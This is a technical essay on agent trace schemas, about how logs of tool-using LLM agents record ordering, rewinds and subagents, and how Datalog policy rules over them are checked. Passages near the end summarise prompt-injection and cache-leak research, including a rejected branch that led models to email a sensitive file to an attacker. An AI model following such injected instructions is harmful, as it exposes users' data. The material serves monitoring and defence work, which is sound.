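# Representing order, branching and subagent nesting in agent trace schemas

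## Agent runs, trace records and the rules written over them

An agent trace schema is the format in which software records what an AI agent did. An agent is a program built around a language model. The model takes the conversation so far as input, and its output may include a request for a tool, such as a database lookup or an email service, which the program then runs. An agent run is one execution of this program, from the user's request to the last step that follows from it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines the trace of a run as its user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and excludes the model's internal reasoning.

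Developers read traces to find out why a run went wrong. They can also check traces against rules, such as a rule that no refund is issued without an approval. These rules depend on relations such as "before", "in the same task" and "because of", which can be hard to establish from a trace. A run can retry a call, execute tools in parallel, abandon one line of work for another and hand jobs to subagents, but the trace usually stores all this as flat records linked by a few fields. Which rules can be checked depends on what those fields record.

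### From a run to its records

A run advances in turns. In a model turn, the model produces text, requests one or more tool calls, or does both. The program executes the calls, possibly in parallel, and adds the results to the context for the model's next turn. Some programs also let the model start a subagent, a second agent with its own context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent works from a task message and does not see the conversation that led to the task. It runs in the background by default and delivers a report at the end. Subagents can start further subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Claude Code writes each subagent's transcript to a separate file, so a single run with subagents produces several sequences of records.

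Here, an event is one recorded step of a run: a message, a tool call, a tool result or an error. A trace is the stored set of event records for a run. Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* describes a minimal format, derived from OpenAI's chat format, in which a trace is a list of messages. Each message has a role and content. An assistant message may also carry a list of tool calls, each with an identifier, and a tool output has an optional field, `tool_call_id`, that repeats the identifier of the call it answers. The format has no dedicated fields for time, the active agent, the branch or the attempt number, so readers have to infer any other structure from the order of the messages.

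Other formats record more. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, timestamps each event and records its parent event if the calling code supplies one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* instead use spans, each of which covers an operation from start to finish. They define spans for invoking an agent and executing a tool, with an optional conversation identifier, and still have the status "Development". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording much more. Each step should include the actor, references to its inputs, the intended action, the tool request and the response, and a retry should identify the attempt it repeats.

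A trace's encoding is the set of fields or relations that record how its events are related. Two formats can store identical messages and results but have different encodings.

### An example run

Consider a customer-service agent with five tools and permission to start subagents. The log lists its events in this order:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| e1 | The user asks for a refund on order 17 and a notice to the customer |
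| e2 | A model turn requests two parallel calls |
| e3 | `lookup_order` runs, first attempt |
| e4 | `policy_check` runs |
| e5 | `policy_check` returns "passed" |
| e6 | The first lookup times out |
| e7 | The program retries `lookup_order` |
| e8 | The lookup returns the order |
| e9 | Branch A, with e5 and e8 in context: the model asks for approval |
| e10 | Branch A: the approval arrives |
| | *The user rewinds to e8* |
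| e11 | Branch B, with e5 and e8 in context: the model starts subagent S in the background |
| e12 | S calls `read_file` on the customer notes |
| e13 | S receives the notes |
| e14 | The main agent calls `issue_refund` while S is still running |
| e15 | S's report reaches the main agent |
| e16 | The main agent emails the customer |

The same events, drawn by what each one continues from or uses:

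```
                 e1 user request
                  |
                 e2 model turn, two parallel calls
                  |
        +---------+---------+
        |                   |
       e3 lookup_order     e4 policy_check
        |                   |
       e6 timeout          e5 "passed"
        |                   |
       e7 lookup_order      |
        |  (retry)          |
       e8 order record      |
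        |                   |
        +---------+---------+
                  |
        +---------+-----------------+
        |                           |
    BRANCH A                    BRANCH B (after the rewind)
        |                           |
       e9 model asks               e11 model starts S ----> e12 S: read_file
        |  for approval             |                        |
       e10 approval                e14 issue_refund         e13 notes reach S
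                                    |                        |
                                   e15 S's report <----------+
                                    |
                                   e16 email to customer
```

Vertical position in the drawing does not represent time. The log lists e13 before e14, but no line joins them because the main agent issued the refund without having heard from S.

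Branches A and B are alternative branches. They share everything up to e8, but no single history contains both. Current products produce such runs. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has a rewind menu and separate commands that branch off a session while leaving the original intact. The menu only lets users return to their own prompts, so rewinding to a tool result such as e8 would require a slightly more permissive system.

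### Facts and Datalog rules

To check a rule automatically, a program first converts the records into facts. A fact is a named relation with its arguments filled in. For example, `Refund(e14)` means that e14 is a refund, and `DependsOn(e16, e15)` means that e15 may have influenced e16. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that checks rules over agent events before an action runs, and sorts its facts into three groups. Event facts describe single events, provenance facts describe the order and dependence among them, and domain facts cover everything else a rule might use, such as a user's role or a file's classification. The trace encoding mostly affects the provenance facts.

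Their rule language is Datalog, which began as a query language for databases. This two-line rule marks every event that the customer notes may have influenced:

```
FromNotes(e) :- NotesResult(e).
FromNotes(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromNotes(d).
```

`:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and e and d stand for any events. An event comes from the notes if it is the result that delivered them, or if it depends on an event that does. The second line is recursive because `FromNotes` appears on both sides.

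*Modern Datalog* (Krötzsch, 2025) defines evaluation as applying every rule to all the facts known so far, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Suppose the facts are `NotesResult(e13)`, `DependsOn(e15, e13)` and `DependsOn(e16, e15)`. The first round yields `FromNotes(e13)`, the second adds `FromNotes(e15)`, the third adds `FromNotes(e16)`, and the fourth adds nothing. The result is the least fixed point, the smallest set of facts that contains the input and to which the rules add nothing new. It does not depend on the order in which an engine tries the rules. Evaluation always stops because rules like these cannot create new identifiers, so they can derive only finitely many facts. For a fixed set of rules, the work grows polynomially with the number of facts.

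Recursion is necessary here because the number of steps between the notes and an email isn't known in advance, and a rule with a fixed number of joins finds chains only up to a fixed length. Krötzsch points out that ordinary first-order logic has the same limit and cannot define the transitive closure of a relation, which Datalog can define in two lines.

Some rules need negation. Datalog engines treat `not P(x)` as true when `P(x)` does not follow from the facts and rules, so anything the trace does not establish counts as false. If negation is combined with recursion, evaluation may never settle. In Krötzsch's example, one rule makes every human who is not an adult underage, and another makes every human who is not underage an adult. Given one human, Alice, neither label holds at first, so both rules fire. Both labels then hold, so neither rule applies, the labels are removed, and the cycle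 repeats.

The usual remedy is stratified negation, which assigns each relation a numbered level. The relation a rule defines must be at least as high as every relation the rule uses without negation, and higher than every relation it negates. Alice's two rules fail this test because "underage" would have to be above "adult" and "adult" above "underage". When such levels exist, the engine finishes the lower ones first, so each negated relation is complete before the engine checks whether something is absent from it.

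Datalog queries with negation are not guaranteed to be monotone, a property that matters a good deal for incomplete traces. *Datalog with Negation and Monotonicity* (Ketsman and Koch, 2020) defines a query q as monotone if I ⊆ J implies q(I) ⊆ q(J) for all sets of facts I and J, so adding facts never removes a conclusion. Datalog without negation can express only monotone queries. With negation, even stratified negation, adding a fact can remove an earlier conclusion.

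### Five test rules

The following rules are ordinary enough for a refund desk, and each puts a different demand on the trace.

- **R1.** A refund only after the policy check has passed.
- **R2.** No refund after a read of the customer notes.
- **R3.** A refund needs an earlier approval in the same task.
- **R4.** No email that depends on the customer notes.
- **R5.** `lookup_order` runs at most once per request.

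In Datalog, leaving out the order number for brevity:

```
Violates1(r) :- Refund(r), not Checked(r).
Checked(r)   :- Refund(r), Passed(p), Before(p, r).

Violates2(r) :- Refund(r), NotesResult(n), Before(n, r).

Violates3(r) :- Refund(r), not Approved(r).
Approved(r)  :- Refund(r), Approval(a), Before(a, r), SameTask(a, r).

Violates4(m) :- Email(m), FromNotes(m).

Violates5(b) :- LookupAttempt(a, q), LookupAttempt(b, q), a != b.
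```

A program can read most of these relations from a single record. For example, an event's kind and content identify it as a refund, an email or an approval. The four exceptions are `Before`, `SameTask` and `DependsOn`, which relate one event to another, and `LookupAttempt(a, q)`, which links an attempt a, meaning one execution of a call, to the request q that it serves. An encoding has to supply these four, or a program checking the rules will have to guess them.

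In the example run, R1 holds because branch B had e5 in its context when it issued the refund. R3 fails because the only approval, e10, belongs to branch A, which the user had abandoned. R4 fails because e16 follows on from S's report and S had the notes. R5 fails because e3 and e7 are two attempts at the same request.

R2 is harder to judge because its wording does not settle which sense of "after" its author had in mind. The notes arrived at e13 and the refund went out at e14, so the rule fails if "after" refers to clock time. But S had not reported by then, and nothing in the notes could have reached the main agent. R2 holds if "after" refers to happens-before, the order set by each participant's own steps and by the messages and results that pass between them.

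R2, R4 and R5 are monotone because they use no negation apart from the inequality in R5, which Ketsman and Koch allow in positive Datalog. R1 and R3 are not monotone, and no rewriting can make them so. For example, a trace with a refund and no approval violates R3. Adding an approval in the right place must remove the violation, but a program without negation would still derive it.

A defect in the trace therefore affects the rules in opposite ways. If the trace omits a `Before` fact, R2 may miss a real breach, while R1 and R3 may raise false alarms. If the trace contains a false `Before` fact, R2 may flag a harmless refund, and R3 may be satisfied by an approval that never applied to the refund. A schema designer who does not know which rules people will write cannot tell whether it is safer to record too much order or too little.

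### When the record cannot tell two runs apart

When a trace is missing a fact, someone can at least notice the gap and repair it. An encoding may also be unable to express a difference, however carefully the program fills in its fields, which we call collapse.

For a run ρ, let F(ρ) be the set of facts that an encoding yields, and R(ρ) the relation that a rule needs, for example all pairs of events in which the first may have influenced the second. Two runs ρ and ρ′ collapse under the encoding, with respect to R, if some one-to-one renaming π of event identifiers gives

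π(F(ρ)) = F(ρ′) although π(R(ρ)) ≠ R(ρ′).

The renaming is there because identifiers are arbitrary. Nothing hangs on whether a program labels an event e5 or 7f3a. Ketsman and Koch build this into their notion of a query by requiring that π(q(I)) = q(π(I)) for every permutation π of the data values. The definition above needs less. Its π changes event identifiers only and leaves tool names, contents and numbers alone, so it also covers rules that mention `lookup_order` by name or compare two numbers. For any such rule q,

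q(F(ρ′)) = q(π(F(ρ))) = π(q(F(ρ))),

which is to say that q returns the same verdict on matching events in both runs. If the right verdicts differ, q is wrong about at least one of them, and so is every other rule that anyone could write over those facts.

Three events are enough for an example. Event n delivers the customer notes, p is a passed policy check, m is an email. The encoding stores the kind of each event and its position in the list:

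```
NotesResult(n).  Passed(p).  Email(m).
Pos(n, 1).       Pos(p, 2).  Pos(m, 3).
```

In the first run, a single agent reads n and p and then writes email m. In the second, n goes to a background subagent, which has not yet reported when the main agent writes m from p alone. R4 forbids the first email and permits the second, but both runs have the same six facts. A strict rule that treats every earlier event as an influence forbids both emails, and a lax rule permits both.

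The text of the records can offer evidence of the difference. For example, an email that repeats a phrase from the notes probably drew on them. *AgentTrails* (2026) rebuilds dependency graphs from chronological logs by weighing evidence of dependence, and reports structure that the raw sequence did not show. It also notes that there are no ground-truth benchmarks for the quality of the result. Evidence of dependence can separate runs that would look identical by position alone, but the dependencies it adds are inferred and may be wrong.

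A weaker failure looks similar from the outside. Here the facts do differ, and the rule language cannot reach the difference. Take a passed check p, a user message u and a refund r. In one run they occur in that order, and in the other the refund comes first and the check last:

```
first run:    Pos(p, 1).  Pos(u, 2).  Pos(r, 3).
second run:   Pos(r, 1).  Pos(u, 2).  Pos(p, 3).
```

With the kinds of the events stored alongside, no renaming of identifiers turns one set into the other, so the runs do not collapse. R1 holds in the first and fails in the second. Yet pure Datalog has no notion of "less than". As Krötzsch explains, it can store numbers and dates as constants but offers no means of inspecting them. To such a language 1 and 3 are two names. Swapping the names turns the first set of facts into the second, and a rule that mentions no particular number must give the refund the same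 verdict in both. (A rule could mention them, requiring the check to stand at position 1, but it would be useless on the next trace.)

The cure is one line, in any engine with built-in comparison:

```
Before(x, y) :- Pos(x, i), Pos(y, j), i < j.
```

An engine without negation has a similar problem with R3. Even if the approval is in the facts of one run and missing from those of the other, the engine cannot report a violation only for the run where it is missing. In both cases, a richer rule language solves the problem for traces already on disk. After a collapse, the stored facts no longer contain the distinction the rule needs, so the only reliable remedy is to record more the next time the agent runs.

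## What "before", "within the same task" and "caused by" can mean

`Before`, `SameTask` and `DependsOn` stand for ordinary phrases that can each mean several things. The same run can satisfy a rule under one meaning and break it under another, so the rule's author has to choose the meanings before anyone can judge whether a trace format can express the rule.

### "Before"

The simplest meaning of "before" is earlier in the log. Record e3 is above e4, so in this sense the lookup came before the policy check, although the model requested both in one turn and the program could have started either first. "Before" can also mean earlier in clock time. This order can differ from log order, because a background subagent that writes its records only when it finishes will put early events late in the log. In the example run the two orders agree, and both place the customer notes (e13) before the refund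 (e14).

"Before" can also compare whole operations, where one comes before another if it ended before the other began. The policy check ran from e4 to e5 and the first lookup from e3 to e6, so they overlapped and neither came before the other. The `read_file` call ended at e13, before the refund began at e14, but S's whole job ran from e11 to e15 and overlapped with the refund. The refund would therefore violate a ban on refunds after the read but not a ban on refunds after the subagent's job, even though the job consisted of little besides the read.

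Happens-before ignores both positions and clocks. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined it for processes that exchange messages. Each process is a sequence of events, and → is the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

1. If one process contains both a and b, and a is the earlier of the two, then a → b.
2. If one process sends a message at a and another process receives it at b, then a → b.
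3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two distinct events are concurrent if neither a → b nor b → a. Because → is the smallest such relation, it is a least fixed point, and three Datalog rules are enough:

```
HB(a, b) :- NextInProcess(a, b).
HB(a, b) :- Delivers(a, b).
HB(a, c) :- HB(a, b), HB(b, c).
```

Lamport also assumes that no event happens before itself, which makes → a strict partial order, and he reads a → b as meaning that a could have affected b. Palumbo and colleagues apply the definition to agents, with participants that include users, agents, tools and outside services. They add that a tool call happens before its result, and that the result happens before any later event that consumes it.

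In the example, the path forward from e13 runs through S's report to e15 and then to the email, e16. It does not pass through e14 because the main agent issued the refund before the report arrived. The path forward from e14 also leads to e15 and e16, but it never reaches S because the main agent sent S nothing after e11. No path connects e13 and e14 in either direction, so they are concurrent. R2 therefore holds under happens-before and fails under the other three meanings. R1 holds under all four because the check result, e5, comes before the refund in the log and by the clock, was complete before the refund started, and was in the main agent's context from e11 on.

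Log order between concurrent events is partly accidental. Happens-before puts e12 before e13 but does not determine where e14 falls between e11 and e15. The program could have logged the three events as e12, e13, e14, as e12, e14, e13, or as e14, e12, e13. The first version fails a check of R2 by log position and the other two pass, although both agents took the same steps in all three. The first version contains spurious order, which is an order between two events when neither could have influenced the other.

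Happens-before depends on what counts as a process. S and the main agent may well run inside one program on one machine. If that program were the process, condition 1 would put all its events in one sequence, and happens-before would be the same as log order. Lamport leaves the choice open and notes that even a single computer can be viewed as a distributed system. For agents, the context is the natural unit, so S and the main agent are separate processes. The code that carries out each parallel tool call, including retries, also counts as a separate process here, so e5 and e7 are concurrent.

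Which meaning fits R2 depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to keep the notes from influencing refund decisions, happens-before is the right test. If the company freezes refunds from the moment anyone opens the notes, the test has to use clock time. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, describes an agent that merges a code change after a test has failed but before the agent receives the result. The merge complies with a rule about what the agent could know, but requiring every check to finish first would make the workflow wait.

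### "Within the same task"

R3 asks for an earlier approval "in the same task". The only candidate is e10, and the refund is e14.

If a task is a session, meaning one continuing conversation, e10 qualifies, and R3 holds provided "earlier" means log order or clock time. This test is loose, because an employee who handles ten orders in one session could cover all ten with one approval unless the rule also compares order numbers. The result also depends on whether the user rewinds or forks the session. If the user had forked it, as Anthropic's Claude Code allows, instead of rewinding it, the refund would belong to a different session from the approval, and R3 would fail.

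An agent invocation is narrower. ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, uses "invocation" for a single user request, and a session can contain many. The example has one request, e1, and both branches are attempts to answer it, so e10 and e14 share an invocation and R3 holds. But a program might open a new invocation when it resumes after a rewind, and then R3 would no longer hold. If the approval came in as a chat message from the user, it could also count as a separate request, and then a "same invocation" test would reject the approval even in a run without any rewind.

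If a task is a branch, R3 fails, because e10 is on branch A and e14 is on branch B. The approval was requested as part of a plan that the user then dropped, and the new plan may involve a different amount or reason. Asking again takes little effort, which also supports this reading, even though someone did approve a refund on order 17 and a refund on that order was issued.

The last candidate is the delegated piece of work. S's job contains e12 and e13. The approval and the refund both belong to the job the user gave the main agent, so R3 holds. If S had issued the refund, an approval given to the main agent would lie outside S's job. Whether that approval should still count is a question about authority. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes checking that the capability behind an action is a subset of the delegating agent's, so a subagent cannot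 gain permissions beyond those it inherits. R3 could similarly accept approvals from an enclosing job and refuse those from a sibling subagent.

None of these scopes settles R3 alone, because the rule also contains the word "earlier". No recorded path leads from e10 to e14, so R3 fails under happens-before however "task" is defined. Palumbo and colleagues combine both conditions in one example, where an API call may go ahead only if its causal history contains an approval for the current session. The refund would fail that test despite the shared session.

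### "Caused by"

R4 forbids an email that depends on the customer notes. The weakest kind of dependence is possible influence, which means that the notes were in the context when the model wrote the email, or that they reached the email through intermediate events. Palumbo and colleagues build their dependency graph this way, counting every message in the history that the program passes to the model as a predecessor of the model's output. They accept surplus edges, which can only block too much, because a missing edge may let a forbidden action through.

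R4 fails because the chain runs from e13 through S's report (e15) to e16, even though the main agent never had e13 in its context.

Programs shorten long conversations before passing them to the model, a step known as compaction, so an event in the conversation may be missing from the model's context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite in which compaction preserved on average only 17% of users' constraints. If a summary had replaced e15 before the email, the chain would run through the summary, but if an empty placeholder had replaced it, there might be no chain. Showing even possible influence therefore requires a record of what each model call received.

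Actual use is a stronger claim, because it means the content of the notes shaped the email. Shared wording is evidence of use but doesn't prove it. If the notes and the email both give the customer's title as "Dr", the title in the email may have come from the order record e8. A lack of shared wording is even weaker evidence that the notes weren't used, because they may have led the model to leave something out.

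Counterfactual dependence means that the email would have been different without the notes. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes the standard test: delete, replace or neutralise an event, run the agent again from that point, and compare. For a run τ and an event e, the effect is

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅]),

where U scores the outcome, for example by whether the agent reached its goal. For R4 such a score is too coarse. Two emails can both complete the job when only one of them repeats a private remark, so a test of R4 would have to compare the emails themselves.

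A model can use an event without its output depending counterfactually on that event, and the reverse is also possible. If the user's request and the notes contain the same instruction, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model drew on both. (One method in the survey detects such redundancy with Shapley values, which average an event's contribution over different combinations of the other events.) Conversely, if the main agent was simply waiting for S, it would have sent no email without e15, even if the email contains nothing from the notes.

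The answer also depends on what replaces the deleted event. Without the order record e8, the agent would have no amount to refund, so the refund depends on e8 even though e8 contains no instruction to issue it. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against instructions hidden in tool results, therefore compares each tool call with what the agent does when the results still supply facts and parameters but have less influence on which actions it takes.

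Reruns are noisy as well. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds everything before one decision fixed and changes only the context at that decision, because a full rerun can diverge for unrelated reasons. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies search agents by removing one of ten retrieved documents and replaying the run from that step. *TRACER* (2026), which learns how much of each tool's output to keep in context, starts both versions from one saved snapshot and gives them the same three random seeds. It also tested a model that predicts these effects without a rerun. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured effects and the right sign in 84% of cases. They are useful for choosing what to investigate, but too weak to establish that an email broke R4.

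A stored trace contains one run. At best, it shows what each model call received, but not what the model would have written from a different context. So a trace alone can normally establish possible influence but not the other two meanings, unless the program also saved a state to restart from.

Relying on possible influence can make harmless actions count as violations. Even if S reported that the notes contain nothing of interest, every later email on the branch would still break R4. Palumbo and colleagues measured a similar problem on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain hostile instructions. Their policy cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The figures do not show how much of that drop came from surplus edges.

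### The abandoned branch

On branch B, the model's context contained e1 to e8 but not e9 or e10. The approval and the refund are not concurrent, because only events in the same history can be concurrent, and no history contains both. Neither fact rules out that e10 influenced e14.

The user saw the approval and then rewound, perhaps because the extra step now looked unnecessary, but the rewind is not among the sixteen logged events. Lamport discusses the same difficulty under the heading "Anomalous Behavior". A person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another machine. The system may order the second request first, because the telephone call took place outside it. No algorithm that works only from the system's own events can guarantee the right order. One remedy is to add the missing information to the system, which here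 would mean logging the rewind as an event after e10 and before e11. ADK does something similar. It logs a rewind as a special request and keeps the undone requests in the log, but leaves them out of later model calls.

Logging the rewind adds a path to happens-before that runs from e10 through the rewind to e14, so R3 now accepts the abandoned approval unless it also requires both events to be on the same branch. The new path is useful for a rule like R4, because if S had read the notes on branch A, the user could have typed something from them into branch B.

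An event can also affect a later one through an outside system. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent system as a set of processes, some of which a checkpoint covers, plus an outside world of payment services, mailboxes and databases. After a rollback, the covered processes return to their saved states, the other processes may be in a different state, and the outside world keeps its current state. The agent resumes from a combination that may never have existed in any uninterrupted run. Suppose the approval at e10 also created an entry in an approval service. The entry would survive the rewind, and `issue_refund` could find it at e14 and pay out. The approval would then have affected the refund without entering the model's context on branch B.

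Wu and colleagues produced a duplicate payment in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. If a restored state predates a payment, a one-time approval can work again. *ACRFence* (2026) identifies the inability to undo outside effects as a case of the output commit problem, long known from work on fault-tolerant systems. Yet *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

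One branch can also affect another through files. In Claude Code, users can restore the conversation to an earlier point and keep the current code. Anthropic warns that even when users restore both, file changes made by shell commands and most subagents remain. The model on a new branch can then read changes made on the abandoned branch.

A partial rollback can also undermine a rule of R1's form. Wu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a repository, scans the clean files and records a pass. Recovery then restores the infected files but keeps the record, and the agent releases the infected files. The scan came before the release in every sense of "before", but the files it covered had since been replaced. An order relation cannot detect this, so the rule has to compare what the agent checked with what it released.

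Sometimes the agent software carries information from one branch to another. *AgentRewind* (2026) does this by design, giving the new branch a memory of earlier attempts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, found an accidental route through the key/value cache, where a model server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. In their test, a rejected branch named an attacker's address as a recipient. The application deleted the branch from its transcript and then prompted the agent to deliver a sensitive file. They compared two versions of this step with identical text, one using the cache left over from the rejected branch and the other using a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript.

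In tests of seven open-weight models on nine variants of the attack, the models sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Decoding was deterministic, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. Two models failed in all nine variants and three in none. The problem arises only when a server keeps a session's cache after the application has dropped the branch. Caches that reuse only text present in the current request don't have this problem.

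The branch is therefore a sensible boundary for R3, since using it usually leads to nothing worse than a repeated question. But for a ban on influence such as R4, the fact that a step is on a different branch does not prove that the forbidden material didn't influence it.

### Verdicts on the example run

In the table, "holds" means that the run complies with the rule. Happens-before covers the sixteen logged events and leaves out the rewind.

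| Rule | Meaning | Deciding fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Earlier in the log | e5 stands above e14 | Holds |
| R1 | Earlier by the clock | e5 occurred before e14 | Holds |
| R1 | Completed before the other started | The check ended at e5, before e14 began | Holds |
| R1 | Happens-before | e5 was in the context from e11 on | Holds |
| R2 | Earlier in the log | e13 stands above e14 | Fails |
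| R2 | Earlier by the clock | e13 occurred before e14 | Fails |
| R2 | Completed before the other started | The read ended at e13, before e14 began | Fails |
| R2 | Happens-before | e13 and e14 are concurrent | Holds |
| R3 | Earlier by log or clock, same session | One session contains e10 and e14 | Holds |
| R3 | Earlier by log or clock, same invocation | Both branches answer e1 | Holds, unless the rewind opens a new invocation |
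| R3 | Earlier by log or clock, same branch | e10 is on A, e14 on B | Fails |
| R3 | Earlier by log or clock, same delegated work | Both belong to the main agent's own job | Holds |
| R3 | Happens-before, with any scope | No logged path leads from e10 to e14 | Fails |
| R4 | Possible influence | e13 leads to e15, and e15 to e16 | Fails |
| R4 | Actual use | Whether the notes shaped the email's text | Open on the trace alone |
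| R4 | Counterfactual dependence | Whether the email would differ without the notes | Open without a rerun |

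## Integer positions

The simplest encoding gives every event an integer, its position in the log, and one event comes before another if its number is smaller. In the example run, e1 has position 1, e2 has position 2, and so on up to 16. With this comparison in place of `Before`, R1 and R2 become:

```
Violates1(r) :- Refund(r), not Checked(r).
Checked(r)   :- Refund(r), Pos(r, j), Passed(p), Pos(p, i), i < j.

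Violates2(r) :- Refund(r), Pos(r, j), NotesResult(n), Pos(n, i), i < j.
```

The policy check passed at position 5 and the refund is at position 14. Since 5 < 14, the engine derives `Checked(e14)` and reports no violation of R1. The notes arrived at position 13, so the engine also derives `Violates2(e14)`. These rules need no recursion because `<` is already transitive, and one number per event is enough to order every pair.

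A program that checks each action before running it can skip the comparison, because everything already in the trace is earlier. SASY's *Policy Walkthrough* shows a Datalog policy for an airline booking agent that numbers its actions, `Actions(idx, a)`, but never compares the numbers. To stop the agent from cancelling a reservation it hasn't looked up, the policy tests whether any lookup result exists yet. The same test would be unreliable on a finished trace, because the lookup fact has no index and a lookup made after the cancellation would also satisfy the rule.

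### One list out of many

A list of events that puts x above y whenever x happens before y is a linear extension of the happens-before relation. Most partial orders have many linear extensions, and a log shows one of them.

The two parallel calls in the example form two chains, e3, e6, e7, e8 for the lookup and e4, e5 for the policy check. If the program may start either call first, the only constraint is that each chain keeps its own order. The six events fill six places in the log. Choosing two places for e4 and e5 fixes everything else, so there are (6 choose 2) = 15 possible logs, including these three:

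```
e3 e4 e5 e6 e7 e8     the log of the example run
e4 e5 e3 e6 e7 e8     the policy check finishes before the lookup starts
e3 e6 e7 e8 e4 e5     the lookup finishes before the policy check starts
```

The same behaviour can produce 45 different logs, counting the three possible places for the refund around e12 and e13. R2 fails in a third of those logs.

The number of possible orderings grows quickly. Five parallel calls, each with a start and a result, can interleave in 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 ways. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng et al., 2026) notes that counting the linear extensions of a partial order is #P-complete in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient exact method.

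Sixteen events form 120 pairs, and the list orders all of them. Happens-before orders only 98. Of the other 22, ten are concurrent, with eight between the two parallel calls and two between the refund and S's reading of the notes. The remaining twelve each pair an event on branch A with one on branch B.

If R2 is about influence, the spurious order of e13 and e14 causes a false alarm, and the positions don't reveal the mistake. Suppose the program instead delayed the retry of `lookup_order` until the policy check had passed. Then e5 would happen before e7, whereas in the original program they are concurrent. Both programs can write identical logs, so a reader can't tell from the log whether e5 happened before e7.

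With the session as the task, R3 makes the opposite error and accepts the abandoned approval. If the user had never rewound and the agent had continued from e10, the log could contain the same sixteen records, but the approval would be genuine. So a rule based only on positions has to accept the refund in both cases or reject it in both.

Logging the rewind, together with the position it returned to, repairs the simple case. Let `Rewind(w, t)` mean that event w is a rewind to position t. An approval a no longer counts for a refund r if some rewind lies between them and goes back past a:

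```
Undone(a, r) :- Rewind(w, t), Pos(a, i), Pos(w, k), Pos(r, j),
                t < i, i < k, k < j.
```

If a rewind record after e10 points to position 8, `Undone` excludes the approval. But it still treats the approval as undone if the user later switches back to branch A and the agent issues a refund there. It also discards events from a background subagent that started before position 8 and kept working through the rewind.

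### Invariant's flow operator

Guardrails, a tool from Invariant Labs for checking and enforcing rules on agents, relies on the order of the message list. A rule names the kinds of event that it matches, so R2 could read:

```
raise "refund after reading the customer notes" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out is tool:read_file
    call is tool:issue_refund
```

According to Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, the flow operator `->` matches when one event follows another with any number of steps in between, while `~>` matches only when no other message comes between the two. An older description in Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack* presents `->` as a data flow relationship, where what the first call retrieved can flow into the second.

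The two explanations agree for a single agent in an unbroken conversation. The program passes the whole list to the model at every turn, so any earlier item could have influenced the later ones. The explanations differ once the list contains a subagent's work or an abandoned branch, and the format doesn't mark either of these.

The result also depends on how a developer assembles the list. If S's records are in the same list as the main agent's, the rule above fires on e13 and e14, which is a false alarm for R2 under happens-before. Giving each agent its own list removes the false alarm, but then a matching rule for R4, with `send_email` in place of `issue_refund`, misses a real breach. It doesn't fire because the notes reached the main agent inside S's report, and the main agent's list contains no `read_file` output.

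Direct succession is more fragile. Invariant's format nests both parallel calls inside one assistant message, and the two outputs follow as separate messages. Only the first output directly follows the calls, so a rule that uses `~>` to match a call with its output will miss the second. Pairing them by `tool_call_id` is safer.

A similar problem affects rules with a limited range. In open-mcp-guardrails, another tool for writing such rules, a developer can forbid calling tool B after tool A and check only the last N calls. If a subagent's calls are in the same history, enough of them can push the call to A out of range before the main agent calls B.

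Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, acquired Guardrails when it bought Invariant Labs in June 2025, as Tech.eu reported in *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025). Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* still documents the rule language. It gives `~>` the same meaning and describes `->` as detecting both flows and the order of operations. Snyk's *Agent Scan* now inspects the agents, skills and tool servers installed on a machine, on demand or at regular intervals.

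A newer product, Agent Guard, handles runtime blocking. Snyk's *Evo Agent Guard Cursor Integration* describes a mix of fixed rules and machine-learning detectors that can block an unsafe action. Snyk first offered it as a private preview. According to Snyk, a later release, Evo Agentic Development Security, was due for general availability on 29 June 2026. It is unclear whether either product still uses the list-based operator.

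### Numbering each stream separately

The usual repair for spurious order between agents is to give each agent its own counter. An event's position is then a pair, (stream, position), and the engine compares two positions only if they belong to the same stream:

```
Before(x, y) :- InStream(x, s, i), InStream(y, s, j), i < j.
```

In the example, the main agent's stream has fourteen events. Its first eleven keep their old numbers, and the refund e14 moves to (main, 12). The subagent's two events become (S, 1) and (S, 2). No `Before` fact now connects e13 with e14, so R2 holds. R1 still holds because e5 and e14 are both in the main stream.

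R3 does not improve, because the abandoned approval is at (main, 10) and so still counts as earlier than the refund. The two parallel calls also remain in one stream and keep their spurious order.

Separate counters also lose real ordering information. S could not have started before e11, and its report could not have reached the main agent before S read the notes, but `Before` now contains neither fact. If a subagent had run the policy check, R1 would raise a false alarm on a refund that waited for the result.

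A program could go further and number every sequential chain on its own: e1 and e2, each parallel call, each branch and S. Counting pairs of events shows the cost:

| What has its own counter | Pairs put in order | Concurrent pairs wrongly ordered | Pairs wrongly ordered across branches | Happens-before pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 120 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Each agent | 92 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
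| Each sequential chain | 16 | 0 | 0 | 82 |

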